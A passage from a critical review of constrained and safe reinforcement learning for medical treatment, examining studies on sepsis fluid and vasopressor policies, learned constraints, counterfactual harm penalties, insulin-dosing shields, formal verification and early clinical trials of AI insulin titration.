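as large as possible, which raises the cost of generated courses and lowers the cost of real ones. Finally, a constrained learning method trains a treatment policy with this cost.

The network is therefore learning to tell generated records from real ones, which can differ in ways other than danger. In the generated records, values for gender and readmission fell within the permitted range only 60 to 70 per cent of the time, so a network could assign a high cost to a record because of an impossible value for gender. The target reward also mattered less than the reasoning implies. When Fang and colleagues varied it from 1 to 50, their main score for the policy stayed between 54.3 and 55.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 1.8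 points at each setting.

### The sepsis results

Fang and colleagues divided MIMIC-III records into four-hour steps, using 14,313 patients for training and 6,275 for validation. Mortality, SOFA scores and lactate all rose with the learned cost. They take this as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of decisions, but it could equally reflect how sick the patients were.

To score a policy, they took equal numbers of patients who survived and who died, and ranked them by how far the policy's dose was from the doctor's. The score is the share of survivors in the closer half, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The table shows this score for fluid and vasopressor together, under four constrained learning methods. The hand-written cost uses the two thresholds above, and GPT-4 wrote a version that also penalises sudden changes in vasopressor.

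| Learning method | No cost | Hand-written cost | GPT-4's cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.0 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 56.2 |
| COptiDICE | 51.3 | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 49.4 | 53.7 | 57.9 | 54.5 |
| Constrained decision transformer | 58.9 | 57.8 | 56.4 | 60.0 |

The main result is an improvement of 8.85 points over DDPG, an earlier sepsis method that scored 51.15. The decision transformer achieved 7.75 of those points without using a cost, and the learned cost added only 1.1, which is less than the standard deviation of either score. Without the second attention layer, the cost no longer tracked mortality, but the policy still scored 59.1, so a better cost seems to have made little difference to this policy.

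The score also favours low doses. Suppose 70 of 100 survivors and 30 of 100 patients who died received no vasopressor. A policy that never gives the drug would match the 100 patients who received none, 70 of whom survived, so it would score 70 per cent. The best policy in the study scored 65.2 per cent for vasopressor alone.

The safety results have the same weakness. Doctors gave more than 0.75 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram a minute in 2.27 per cent of cases, and DDPG recommended it in 7.44 per cent. DDPG also changed the dose by more than 0.75 between steps in 21 per cent of cases, against 2.45 per cent for doctors. With the learned cost, the decision transformer never did either. Its highest dose was 0.11, near the bottom of the range of 0.1 to 0.2 that Fang and colleagues call typical. They consider this more appropriate than the result with the hand-written cost, which led to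 almost no vasopressor. But a patient in severe shock may need several times 0.11, and the test doesn't count doses that are too low.

Another result is hard to reconcile with such low doses. The policy's vasopressor doses differed from the doctors' by a root mean square of 1.13, while a policy of giving none differed by 0.32. If the policy never gives more than 0.11, the first figure can be at most 0.43 (0.32 + 0.11). The two results must use different units, data or versions of the policy.

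Estimates of the total reward also conflict. The Constraint Transformer ranked first of ten policies, at −3.51, when patients were weighted by how well their treatment matched the policy. It ranked last, at −3.08, on a doubly robust estimate, which combines such weights with a learned model of outcomes. The next worst policy scored −1.55 on that estimate.

### The ventilation results

In the second experiment, the policy set the oxygen concentration and PEEP, the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. Each had seven levels, and training used data from 13,846 patients. The policy's PEEP settings typically differed from the doctors' by 2.9 cm of water, compared with 5.5 for the next closest policy. Its oxygen settings were about as close to the doctors' as those of conservative Q-learning.

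The simple weighted estimate put its total reward at 0.86, below the 1.01 for a policy that always used the highest settings. Survival earns only 1 point, and no doctor would give every patient maximum pressure and oxygen. The doubly robust estimate also ranked the maximum settings higher, by −0.10 to −0.15, though a version of the weighted estimate based on resampled data reversed the order. An evaluation that can rank such a policy higher is poor evidence that another policy is safe.

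### Why is a treatment missing from the records?

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether limits can be inferred from behaviour, using a simulation with known rules. Simulated travellers crossed a small map on which water was forbidden. Half preferred grass and half preferred rock. From 20 journeys, the program correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked permitted squares that nobody had happened to visit.

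Over 50 repetitions, 87 per cent of the squares the method marked as forbidden were truly forbidden, and it found 96 per cent of all forbidden squares. Patient records leave far more of the possible states and treatments unobserved, as the many unsupported treatments in ICU-Sepsis show.

Shah and colleagues suggest using differences between people to distinguish what they dislike from what is prohibited, and propose cancer care as an application. If patients who put comfort first refuse a harsh chemotherapy while those who want to live longer accept it, the refusals reflect a preference. If neither group ever receives it, a shared limit is more likely. In the grid world, however, the two percentages were already 86 and 94 with one set of preferences, before allowing for two sets raised them.

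Even a treatment that nobody receives may be missing because the hospital did not stock it, because it cost too much or because it was out of fashion. Each explanation predicts something different:

- If supply was the reason, doctors should begin to use the treatment soon after the hospital acquires it, for patients like those who previously went without.
- If price was the reason, use should change with the price or the patient's insurance, while the medical facts stay the same.
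- If fashion was the reason, doctors who see similar patients should differ widely in how often they use it. Where a rota decides which doctor a patient sees, comparing the patients' outcomes can show whether the treatment does harm.

Notes that record an allergy or another reason for withholding a drug would support the safety explanation, as would harm in the few patients who received it. A randomised trial would be better evidence, where one is ethical. Fang and colleagues used data from a single hospital, so they could not compare hospitals with different supplies or habits.

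The opposite error is to treat a common mistake as safe. Inverse learning assumes that nearly all recorded decisions were justified, including those in the cases of untreated low blood pressure that Festor and colleagues found. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that recorded decisions are optimal may not hold.

### The inferred limit includes the hospital's capabilities

Even perfect clinicians' records would not distinguish the harm itself from the states that inevitably lead to it. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, the method recovers every state from which failure is inevitable, not just the failure. This is because an expert who avoids crashing also avoids every position from which a crash must follow, so the records look the same whether the rule forbids only the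 crash or those positions too.

In a test with simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle, the inferred forbidden area was close to the obstacle itself when the car could turn and brake well. The area was larger for a less agile car, because the driver had to turn away sooner.

An inferred constraint could be useful in medicine because it would identify danger before the patient is injured. But like a dead-end, it would depend on the treatments available, so a hospital with more options would not need all the same bans.

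Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only what all of them forbid. Using this method across hospitals would remove bans that arise because one hospital lacks equipment, but it would also remove a justified ban if a single hospital routinely ignored it.

### Whose safety does an average protect?

As the earlier examples with frail and robust patients showed, a policy can meet a limit on average harm and still leave one group worse off. The difficult case is when the two groups look identical in the records, so the program cannot treat them differently. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address it by comparing each patient's outcome with what would have happened under a *reference treatment*. With $Y(a)$ for the outcome under treatment $a$ and $a'$ for the reference, the harm rate among patients in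 state $x$ is

$$HR(x;a,a')=P\big(Y(a)<Y(a')\mid x\big)$$

The program then subtracts $\beta$ times this rate from the outcome at each step. Suppose every patient would score 60 with medication, while with surgery half would score 70 and the other half 56. Surgery for everyone raises the average from 60 to 63 but harms the half who would score 56. Its adjusted value is $63-0.5\beta$, so the program chooses medication once $\beta$ exceeds 6.

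With that choice, everyone in the first half loses 10 points, but this does not count as harm. The reference treatment has a harm rate of zero by definition, however many patients would have done better with something else. The choice of reference therefore determines whose losses count as harm. A cautious reference protects patients from overtreatment but does not help those who needed the stronger treatment.

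Li and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with four patients who each face the choice between surgery and medication twice. Surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30 and harms patients in half of the decisions. Surgery followed by medication lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

### Harm that no record can show

No patient receives both treatments at the same moment, so nobody observes individual harm directly. Estimating it requires two strong assumptions. The first is that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The second concerns how a patient's two possible outcomes are related. If they follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$ and correlation $\rho$, the harm rate is

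$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(x,a')-r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right)$$

where $r$ is the average outcome and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Suppose surgery is 3 points better on average and both standard deviations are 10. The harm rate is 42 per cent if $\rho=0$, 25 per cent if $\rho=0.9$ and zero if $\rho=1$. All three are consistent with the same data, even from a perfect randomised trial. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

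They also prove that the learned policy's total harm approaches that of the ideal policy for the same $\beta$ as the amount of data grows, and that this happens faster when the best treatment is easy to identify. The proof does not guarantee that harm stays below a chosen level, because the ideal policy for a small $\beta$ may harm many people.

Li and colleagues applied the method to 8,916 synthetic patients with HIV, each with 60 monthly records and four possible drug combinations. The table gives the results for $\rho=0$.

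| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores harm | 6.06 | 26.8 |
| Penalises harm, $\beta=3$ | 5.32 | 12.2 |
| Penalises harm, $\beta=5$ | 5.11 | 8.1 |
| Penalises harm, $\beta=7$ | 5.10 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 3.36 | 33.9 |
| Past treatment | 3.35 | 38.3 |

With $\beta=5$, the penalty removed 70 per cent of the harm and 16 per cent of the benefit. At correlations of 0.5 and 1, the same penalty removed just under 60 per cent of the harm. The harm rate of the policy that ignores harm stayed at 26.8 per cent for all three correlations, although under the formula it should change with the correlation. Li and colleagues apparently retrained their own policy for each correlation but did not recalculate the harm rates of the other policies, so the table does not show how much the true harm rate could vary.

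The policy representing past treatment gives each drug combination as often as it appears in the records, regardless of the patient's condition. Doctors do take that condition into account, so the policy's poor result does not show that they chose no better than chance.

The method also assesses harm by comparing outcomes within the same month, so a drug that helps now but causes resistance a year later does not count as harmful, though the later outcomes still lower the total reward. Because the evaluation also weights each month separately, it estimates how the policy would perform in the conditions that past treatment produced, rather than those the new policy would produce over five years.

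### Letting patients adjust the policy

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) gives part of the choice to the patient. Its method, PAINT, shows people with type 1 diabetes a record of their past glucose and insulin. Below the record, they draw a line that is high where they were satisfied with how things went and low where they were not. A network learns a reward from these sketches and applies it to the rest of the patient's records.

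A second policy, trained beforehand to minimise the Magni risk score, serves as the safe starting point. PAINT then chooses the dose that maximises

$$\lambda\,Q(s,a)-\big(a-a_{\text{safe}}\big)^2$$

where $Q$ is the expected total of the patient's own reward, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the dose from the safe policy, and the patient sets $\lambda$ with a slider. If each extra unit of insulin adds $q$ to $Q$, the best dose is $a_{\text{safe}}+\lambda q/2$. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles the departure from the safe dose, and nothing in the formula caps it. The formula also treats half a unit too much like half a unit too little, although too much insulin is the more immediate danger. The restriction is a penalty on distance, so a maximum safe dose would have to come from a separate limit.

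Emerson and colleagues tested PAINT on three virtual patients (an adult, an adolescent and a child), using formulas in place of human sketches. Each patient had about six months of data, with three weeks labelled. PAINT did better on time in range, time below range and variability than a standard insulin controller adjusted for the same goals. Overall risk was lower when the goal was to improve time in range or variability, and about the same when it was to improve time below range.

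The policies did not always match the labels. When the labels rewarded more insulin in the two hours before regular meals, PAINT gave more after the meals instead. Time in range after eating still rose from 33 to 44 per cent. Emerson and colleagues suggest that doses before meals varied too little in the records for PAINT to learn from them.

Another test concerned false low glucose readings, which occur when a patient lies on the sensor. The labels rewarded insulin whenever the reading changed by more than 15 mg/dL in five minutes, so the program kept the dose higher during these episodes. Glucose then varied slightly less over the next eight hours. But a real fall can be just as fast, and insulin would make it worse. A rule based on the readings alone cannot distinguish a real fall from a false one, as a patient who knows the sensor was compressed can.

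PAINT still performed well when 80 per cent of the labels were the reverse of what the patient wanted, and got markedly worse only when all of them were reversed. This protects patients from their own labelling mistakes, but it also suggests that the sketches have limited influence. The three goals in this test were close to what the safe policy already pursued, so the doses might hardly change for a patient with a more unusual aim.

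## Do learned limits hold for new patients and longer treatment?

Constrained training adjusts a policy until its cost meets the limit for the simulated patients it learns from. A clinic would use the policy on other patients, and for longer than a training episode. Kwon and colleagues used their diabetes simulator to test whether the limits still hold under those conditions.

### One training patient, nine new ones

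The simulator covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one. The program recommends doses and meals, and a model of patient behaviour determines whether the patient follows the advice. The slow background supply of insulin stays fixed.

Kwon and colleagues compared eight constrained methods, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a projection method (PCPO), and versions of PPO and TRPO with an added multiplier (PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag). With each method, they trained nine policies, one for every combination of the three diabetes settings with a child, an adolescent and an adult. Each policy learned from a single virtual patient in one-day episodes, then treated nine new patients for seven days without further training.

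| Method | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, new patients (%) | Average risk, training patient | Average risk, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
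| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

As examples of their safety requirements, Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80 per cent and an average Kovatchev risk index below 5. Seven of the eight methods met both with the training patient, but none did with the new patients. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for those seven. PCPO, the eighth, showed almost no drop, but only because it had already failed in training.

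The new patients were not necessarily in danger. Under the seven better methods, their average time in range was still above the American Diabetes Association's goal of 70 per cent. The index counts high glucose as well as low, so the extra risk could come mostly from highs.

A gap was likely because the program trained on only one patient. A single patient's physiology is the easiest to memorise, although Kwon and colleagues argue that this restriction keeps the program from memorising many patients' physiology. If two units of insulin lower the training patient's glucose by 80 mg/dL, the program doesn't learn to dose more cautiously for someone whose glucose would fall by 120. The results therefore show that a limit learned on one patient does not automatically hold for others, but not how well the same methods would work after training on hundreds.

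Some of the new patients may also be harder to treat under any policy. Training a separate policy on each of them would show how much of the drop comes from a failure to generalise. If even those policies kept glucose in range only 78 per cent of the time, most of the drop would be due to the patients being harder to treat.

The test also changes the patient and the length of treatment together. Errors could build up over a week, but the results combine the effects of both changes in one figure. Testing the policies on the training patient for seven days and on the new patients for one day would separate these effects. Because all eight methods use constraints, the comparison cannot show whether a constraint makes a policy safer for new patients than no constraint.

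### A forecast before every dose

Kwon and colleagues' remedy leaves the policy as it is and adds a shield, which checks treatments at the time of use. The shield takes the doses that the policy is most likely to choose and pairs each with every meal size the program can recommend. It forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each pair. If the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL, or rises above an upper threshold set somewhat below 180, the shield makes that action less likely:

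$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,e^{M(s,a')}}$$

Here $M$ is negative for a discouraged action and can be positive for one the clinical rules favour. Under a separate rule, when glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin regardless of the forecast and gives a fast-acting carbohydrate snack, for example 15 grams.

A forecast based on the average patient would have the same weakness as the policy. The forecasting network therefore learns several typical patterns of glucose change and mixes them to fit each new patient. The weights $w$ of the mixture minimise

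$$\|Gw-y\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $y$ is how the patient's glucose changed in recent periods and $G$ contains what each pattern would have predicted for them. The second term keeps the weights small. This calculation is quick and requires no retraining, but it does require some data from the new patient, which the unshielded policies never received. A policy that could adapt to the same data might close part of the gap without a shield.

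On simulated patients, the two-hour forecasts were off by 2.8 mg/dL on average. A simpler version of the network was off by 3.2 and a transformer by 4.1.

### Why a margin of 10 mg/dL protects the limit of 70

Let $\hat G_\tau$ be the forecast for time $\tau$ and $G_\tau$ the glucose level that follows. A dose passes the check for low glucose if $\hat G_\tau\ge 80$ throughout the two hours. If the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high, then at every moment

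$$G_\tau=\hat G_\tau-(\hat G_\tau-G_\tau)\ge 80-10=70$$

If the forecast stays within the margin with probability at least $1-\alpha$, glucose stays at or above 70 with at least that probability. A forecast that is too low may block a useful dose, but it cannot break this guarantee. The guarantee holds for any learning method and for any patient for whom the forecast is that reliable.

The size of $\alpha$ depends on the worst error in each window, so it can't be calculated from the mean absolute error alone. The root mean square error was 4.4 mg/dL. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high about 1.2 per cent of the time. A window counts towards $\alpha$ if any of its 24 forecasts is that far off, so $\alpha$ could be anywhere from 1.2 to 28 per cent, depending on how much the large errors cluster in the same windows. Large errors are probably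 more common than this assumes, because the root mean square error is 1.57 times the mean absolute error, compared with 1.25 times for a normal distribution.

Real patients are harder to predict. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a patient model from Shanghai hospital records. Its glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (38 mg/dL), though it predicted up to a day ahead, which is harder than forecasting two hours ahead. Still, with a 38 mg/dL margin at each end of the 70 to 180 mg/dL range, the shield would accept only predictions from 108 to 142 mg/dL.

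If researchers measure $\alpha$ over all forecasts rather than for each situation, the share of dangerous doses among those the shield passes can be much higher than $\alpha$. Suppose 90 of 100 candidate doses would take glucose below 70, and the forecast is badly wrong only for five of those 90, which it predicts are safe. The shield passes these five along with the ten safe doses, so a third of the doses that pass are dangerous, although $\alpha$ is only 5 per cent.

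### What the shield achieved

The table shows how the shield changed time in range for the new patients, in percentage points. The last column shows the change in the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of glucose as a percentage of its average. A lower coefficient means steadier glucose.

| Method | Type 1, pump | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump | Variability, type 2, no pump |
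|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

The largest gains were in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose from 79 to 93 per cent with PPO-Lag and from 82 to 95 per cent with CPO. For type 1, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.1 points, but the eight figures average 4.5. The reported average is close to that of the six methods that improved.

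In patients without a pump, three methods kept glucose in range slightly more often but with larger swings. Kwon and colleagues cite clinical evidence that such swings contribute to complications and the risk of hypoglycaemia, even when time in range is the same. It is therefore unclear whether the shield improved safety for these patients.

A simpler shield with fixed rules about current glucose and active insulin often did worse than no shield. It corrected high glucose with a large dose, which caused low glucose, then recommended food, which caused another high. It did better than the forecasting shield only when the policy itself was very poor, as with PCPO, because the forecasting shield adjusts the policy's own probabilities and can't help much if the policy assigns good doses very low probability.

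### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers one two-hour window. A week contains 84 such windows, and if each carries an independent 1 per cent risk of low blood glucose, the chance of at least one low is 57 per cent. A dose can also meet the limit because its effect comes after the window ends. The patient could then end the window at 85 mg/dL with too much active insulin to avoid a low.

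The shield also makes dangerous doses less likely without ruling them out. If the policy gives a dangerous dose 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent, a penalty of $M=-3$ on the dangerous dose reduces its probability only to 31 per cent. If every available action receives the same penalty, the probabilities do not change. The theorem applies only to doses that pass the check, so it gives no safety guarantee when the policy selects one that failed.

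Kwon and colleagues switch off the forecasts between 60 and 80 mg/dL and rely on the policy there, because they found that small errors in this range made the shield repeatedly recommend rescue snacks. But a warning should help a patient at 75 mg/dL whose glucose is falling, and a patient between 60 and 70 is already hypoglycaemic. A policy that copes badly with new patients is therefore in control when a mistake leaves little time to react.

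Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong, and that the shield needs testing on real clinical data.

### Checking every course of treatment in a sepsis model

In a small enough model, nobody has to rely on forecasts or sample runs. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, uses formal verification, which calculates the exact probability that a policy leads to some event. For each state $s$, the probability $p(s)$ of reaching the event satisfies

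$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,p(s')$$

with $p=1$ where the event has occurred and $p=0$ where it can no longer occur. Solving these equations together covers every possible course of treatment, however long.

Gross illustrates the idea with a small model. In the first state, the first treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second state with probability 0.7. The second treatment leads to the second state with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. Patients who reach the second state survive with probability 0.8. The survival rate is therefore $0.3+0.7\times0.8$, or 86 per cent, with the first treatment and $0.4\times0.8$, or 32 per cent, with the second. Every policy in this model has a survival rate between 32 and 86 per cent.

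The full analysis uses ICU-Sepsis, the simulator built from MIMIC-III. "High" in the table means the top quarter of the simulator's states.

| Event | Lowest probability under any policy (%) | Highest probability under any policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 63.3 | 87.5 |
| Survival without ever having a high SOFA score | 29.9 | 46.7 |
| High SOFA and high lactate at the same time | 20.5 | 41.5 |

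These bounds show whether a safety limit can be met before anyone trains a policy. In this model, at least 44.3 per cent of patients reach a high SOFA score under every policy, so a limit of 40 per cent cannot be met and a multiplier enforcing it would rise indefinitely. Gross calls such states unavoidable. They include states that patients are already in on admission, which no treatment could have prevented.

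Gross also trained a neural network to copy the best policy, then let it keep learning behind a strict shield that replaced any inferior treatment with an optimal one. Unlike the diabetes shield, this one could forbid treatments outright, because the model gives the exact value of each treatment. The network reached a survival rate of 87.5 per cent, the highest possible.

In a second check, Gross shuffled one input at a time and recorded how often the recommended treatment changed. In 93.4 per cent of states, the most influential input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, rather than anything about the patient's organs. The survival rate had not shown this weakness. The simulator has only about 700 patient states, so the network may have used the previous dose mainly to tell them apart. In a hospital where doctors give fluid differently, the same policy could recommend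 the wrong treatment even for illnesses it was trained on.

The calculations are exact for the simulator, but not for patients. The lowest survival rate, 63.3 per cent, depends on the simulator's default assumption about rarely used treatments. Alif and colleagues showed that the rate would be close to zero if the simulator assumed those treatments were fatal. Gross notes that clinical standards may have changed since the records were made, and warns against using the benchmark to guide medical practice.

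### Training for a disease that may not follow the model

Another approach is to train the policy on patients who differ from the best available model, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does for advanced prostate cancer. The drug abiraterone suppresses cancer cells that depend on testosterone, but those cells compete with resistant cells and hold them back. Continuous treatment removes this competition, so adaptive therapy pauses the drug before the testosterone-dependent cells disappear.

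The model has $S$ sensitive and $R$ resistant cells:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=r_S S\left(1-\frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\right),\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=r_R R\left(1-\frac{\alpha S+R}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $u$ is 1 during treatment and 0 during a break, $r_S$ and $r_R$ are the growth rates of sensitive and resistant cells, and $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells the body can support. Treatment cuts the number of sensitive cells the body can support by $\lambda$, which is 95 per cent. With $\alpha=6$, one sensitive cell slows the growth of resistant cells as much as six resistant cells would. The value of $\alpha$ comes from the records of only 32 patients, so it could easily be wrong.

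Every month for up to 65 months, the policy decides whether to treat, based on the history of treatment and of PSA, a blood marker of the tumour's size. The only hard constraint is that the policy must treat in the first month and whenever measured PSA is at or above its starting level. The reward is one point for each month before the tumour grows to 20 per cent above its original size.

In 1,000 virtual patients, continuous treatment delayed progression by an average of 15.8 months. An existing rule, which stops the drug when PSA has halved and restarts it when PSA returns to its original level, delayed progression by 29.6 months, and the learned policy delayed it by 50.4 months. Xie and colleagues count a patient as harmed if progression comes more than three months sooner than it would have under continuous treatment. They could count harm directly because a simulator can run both continuous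 treatment and an alternative on the same patient. The existing rule harmed 28.4 per cent of patients, and the learned policy harmed 0.2 per cent.

Random errors of about 20 per cent in PSA cut the learned policy's average to 33.0 months and raised its harm rate to 14.4 per cent. The hard constraint also failed with these errors, because PSA can read 2 per cent below its starting level when the tumour is 20 per cent above its original size, and the rule then does not restart treatment until after progression. Training with such errors raised the average to 44.5 months and cut the harm rate to 2.0 per cent, but it shortened the average by about four months when PSA was accurate.

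To prepare a policy for changes in the disease itself, Xie and colleagues train it against an adversary $\sigma$:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\;J(\pi,\sigma)$$

The disease has 32 versions, with different growth rates and strengths of competition. In a chosen share of months, an adversary picks the version that is worst for the policy, and in the rest the version is random. A policy trained with the adversary choosing in a quarter of months lost only 1.6 months when the original model was correct. When the adversary chose in a quarter of months, progression took 46.6 months under this policy, compared with 39.1 under the ordinary learned policy. Even when the adversary chose every month, policies trained this way harmed at most 1.7 per cent of patients, compared with 29.1 per cent for the ordinary policy.

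These results are strong within the model, but every version of the model uses the same two equations, and a tumour that develops a new kind of resistance might not fit any version. The reward is also an average, and no constraint limits the number of patients harmed, so the low harm rates are not guaranteed.

The study also suggests that the large gap in the diabetes benchmark comes partly from training on one patient. Xie and colleagues trained on 512 new virtual patients in each of 2,000 updates. On the 32 patients fitted to real records, the ordinary learned policy averaged 48.4 months, close to the 50.4 months it averaged in the virtual group. The virtual population was built around those 32 patients, but policies trained on a broader population designed without reference to them did about as well.

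### Insulin doses for real patients

The most advanced published test of reinforcement-learned insulin doses in patients appears to be a hospital trial of RL-DITR with 16 participants. Wang and colleagues (not the MedGym group) trained the program on the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes. Its policy learns in a model of the patient and is penalised for departing from the doctors' recorded doses. The program has no separate penalty or limit for hypoglycaemia. The reward is −1 for any glucose reading below 70 mg/dL. For higher readings it follows a version of the Kovatchev index that also has a minimum of −1, so readings of 69, 40 and 300 mg/dL all receive the same reward.

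*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of a related system called iNCDSS. Inpatients with type 2 diabetes were randomly assigned to insulin doses from the system or from senior endocrinologists. Several researchers worked on both systems, but Ying and colleagues describe iNCDSS only as machine learning and trace it to a different earlier study, so it may not use reinforcement learning. They also describe no explicit safety constraint.

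| | RL-DITR | iNCDSS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 149, of whom 75 received the system's doses |
| Hospitals | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison group | none | senior endocrinologists |
| Follow-up | up to 5 days | 5 days |
| Clinician oversight | doctors confirmed doses twice a day and could reject them | doctors reviewed doses every morning |
| Recommendations adopted | 90.2% | 98.9% |
| Time in range | 61.4% on the first day, 85.5% on the last | 76.4%, against 73.6% for the endocrinologists |
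| Time with low glucose | below 70: 1.2% on the first day, 1.3% on the last | 54 to 70: 3.3%, against 3.1% for the endocrinologists |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | none | none |

The RL-DITR trial had no comparison group, so the improvement is hard to attribute to the program. The patients were in hospital to bring their glucose down, and they ate standard meals at regular times. Their average glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that doctors adjusting the insulin themselves would achieve about the same reduction.

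The iNCDSS trial is much better evidence. The difference in time in range was 2.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. This rules out a disadvantage of 6 points, the most that Ying and colleagues had said they would accept. The interval also includes zero, so the trial does not show that the system is better than the endocrinologists.

Neither trial was large enough to estimate the rate of rare harm precisely. The true rate of severe episodes could still be as high as 17 per cent per stay when none occurred in 16 patients, and about 4 per cent when none occurred in 75. Both figures apply only to doses that a doctor had approved. Doctors rejected about one in ten RL-DITR recommendations, and the trial cannot show what would have happened if patients had received those doses.

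Five days is also too short to test whether a policy remains safe as a patient's life and illness change. *Personalised Insulin Adjustment with Reinforcement Learning* (Panagiotou, Brigato and colleagues, 2025) comes closer with a 90-day simulation of ABBA, a program for home use that advises people who inject insulin several times a day and keeps learning from each patient's readings. In 101 simulated adults with type 1 diabetes, ABBA kept glucose in range 80.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for a standard dose calculator. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 0.9 per cent of the time with ABBA and 4.4 per cent with the calculator. ABBA's advantage in time in range grew from 2.4 percentage points in the first four weeks to 13.0 in the last four. Results were similar for 101 simulated adults with type 2 diabetes. However, every virtual patient in both groups followed every recommendation.

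ABBA has explicit limits on its settings, but none on the time a patient spends with low glucose. For instance, the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate must stay between half and twice its starting value. Long-acting insulin must be at least a quarter of the previous day's total dose. Panagiotou and colleagues present this minimum as a safety measure, but it guards only against too little insulin. For type 1 diabetes, the quantity ABBA minimises gives lows ten times the weight of highs, and for type 2 it reverses these weights.

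ABBA's developers at the University of Bern have since tested it in adults with type 1 diabetes who inject insulin, in a first feasibility study reported in ARTORG Center's *AI for personalized diabetes management*. A multicentre clinical study was under way by May 2026, according to ARTORG Center's *Adaptive Diabetes Management*. Panagiotou and colleagues had planned a randomised trial, MELISSA, in several countries to test whether ABBA is better than standard care for type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

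Longer trials of adaptive insulin advice are feasible. *Safety and efficacy of an adaptive bolus calculator for Type 1 diabetes* describes a randomised trial in which 37 adults were to use an adaptive calculator for 12 weeks and an ordinary one for another 12. PEPPER, another adaptive adviser, has an explicit limit on mealtime doses that changes with the patient's condition. Neither system uses reinforcement learning. In *Safety and Feasibility of the PEPPER Adaptive Bolus Advisor and Safety System*, Avari, Leal and colleagues found in a randomised trial that PEPPER was safe but did not improve glucose control. Participants felt that they had hypoglycaemia more often with PEPPER, although the time they spent in it was no different.

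Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials up to 24 July 2026 and found seven, including the iNCDSS trial. They found no increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but judged the trials small and short. One had six participants, who used the system for a week. The review's definition of artificial intelligence includes programs that look up similar past cases, so fewer than seven of the trials are relevant to reinforcement learning.
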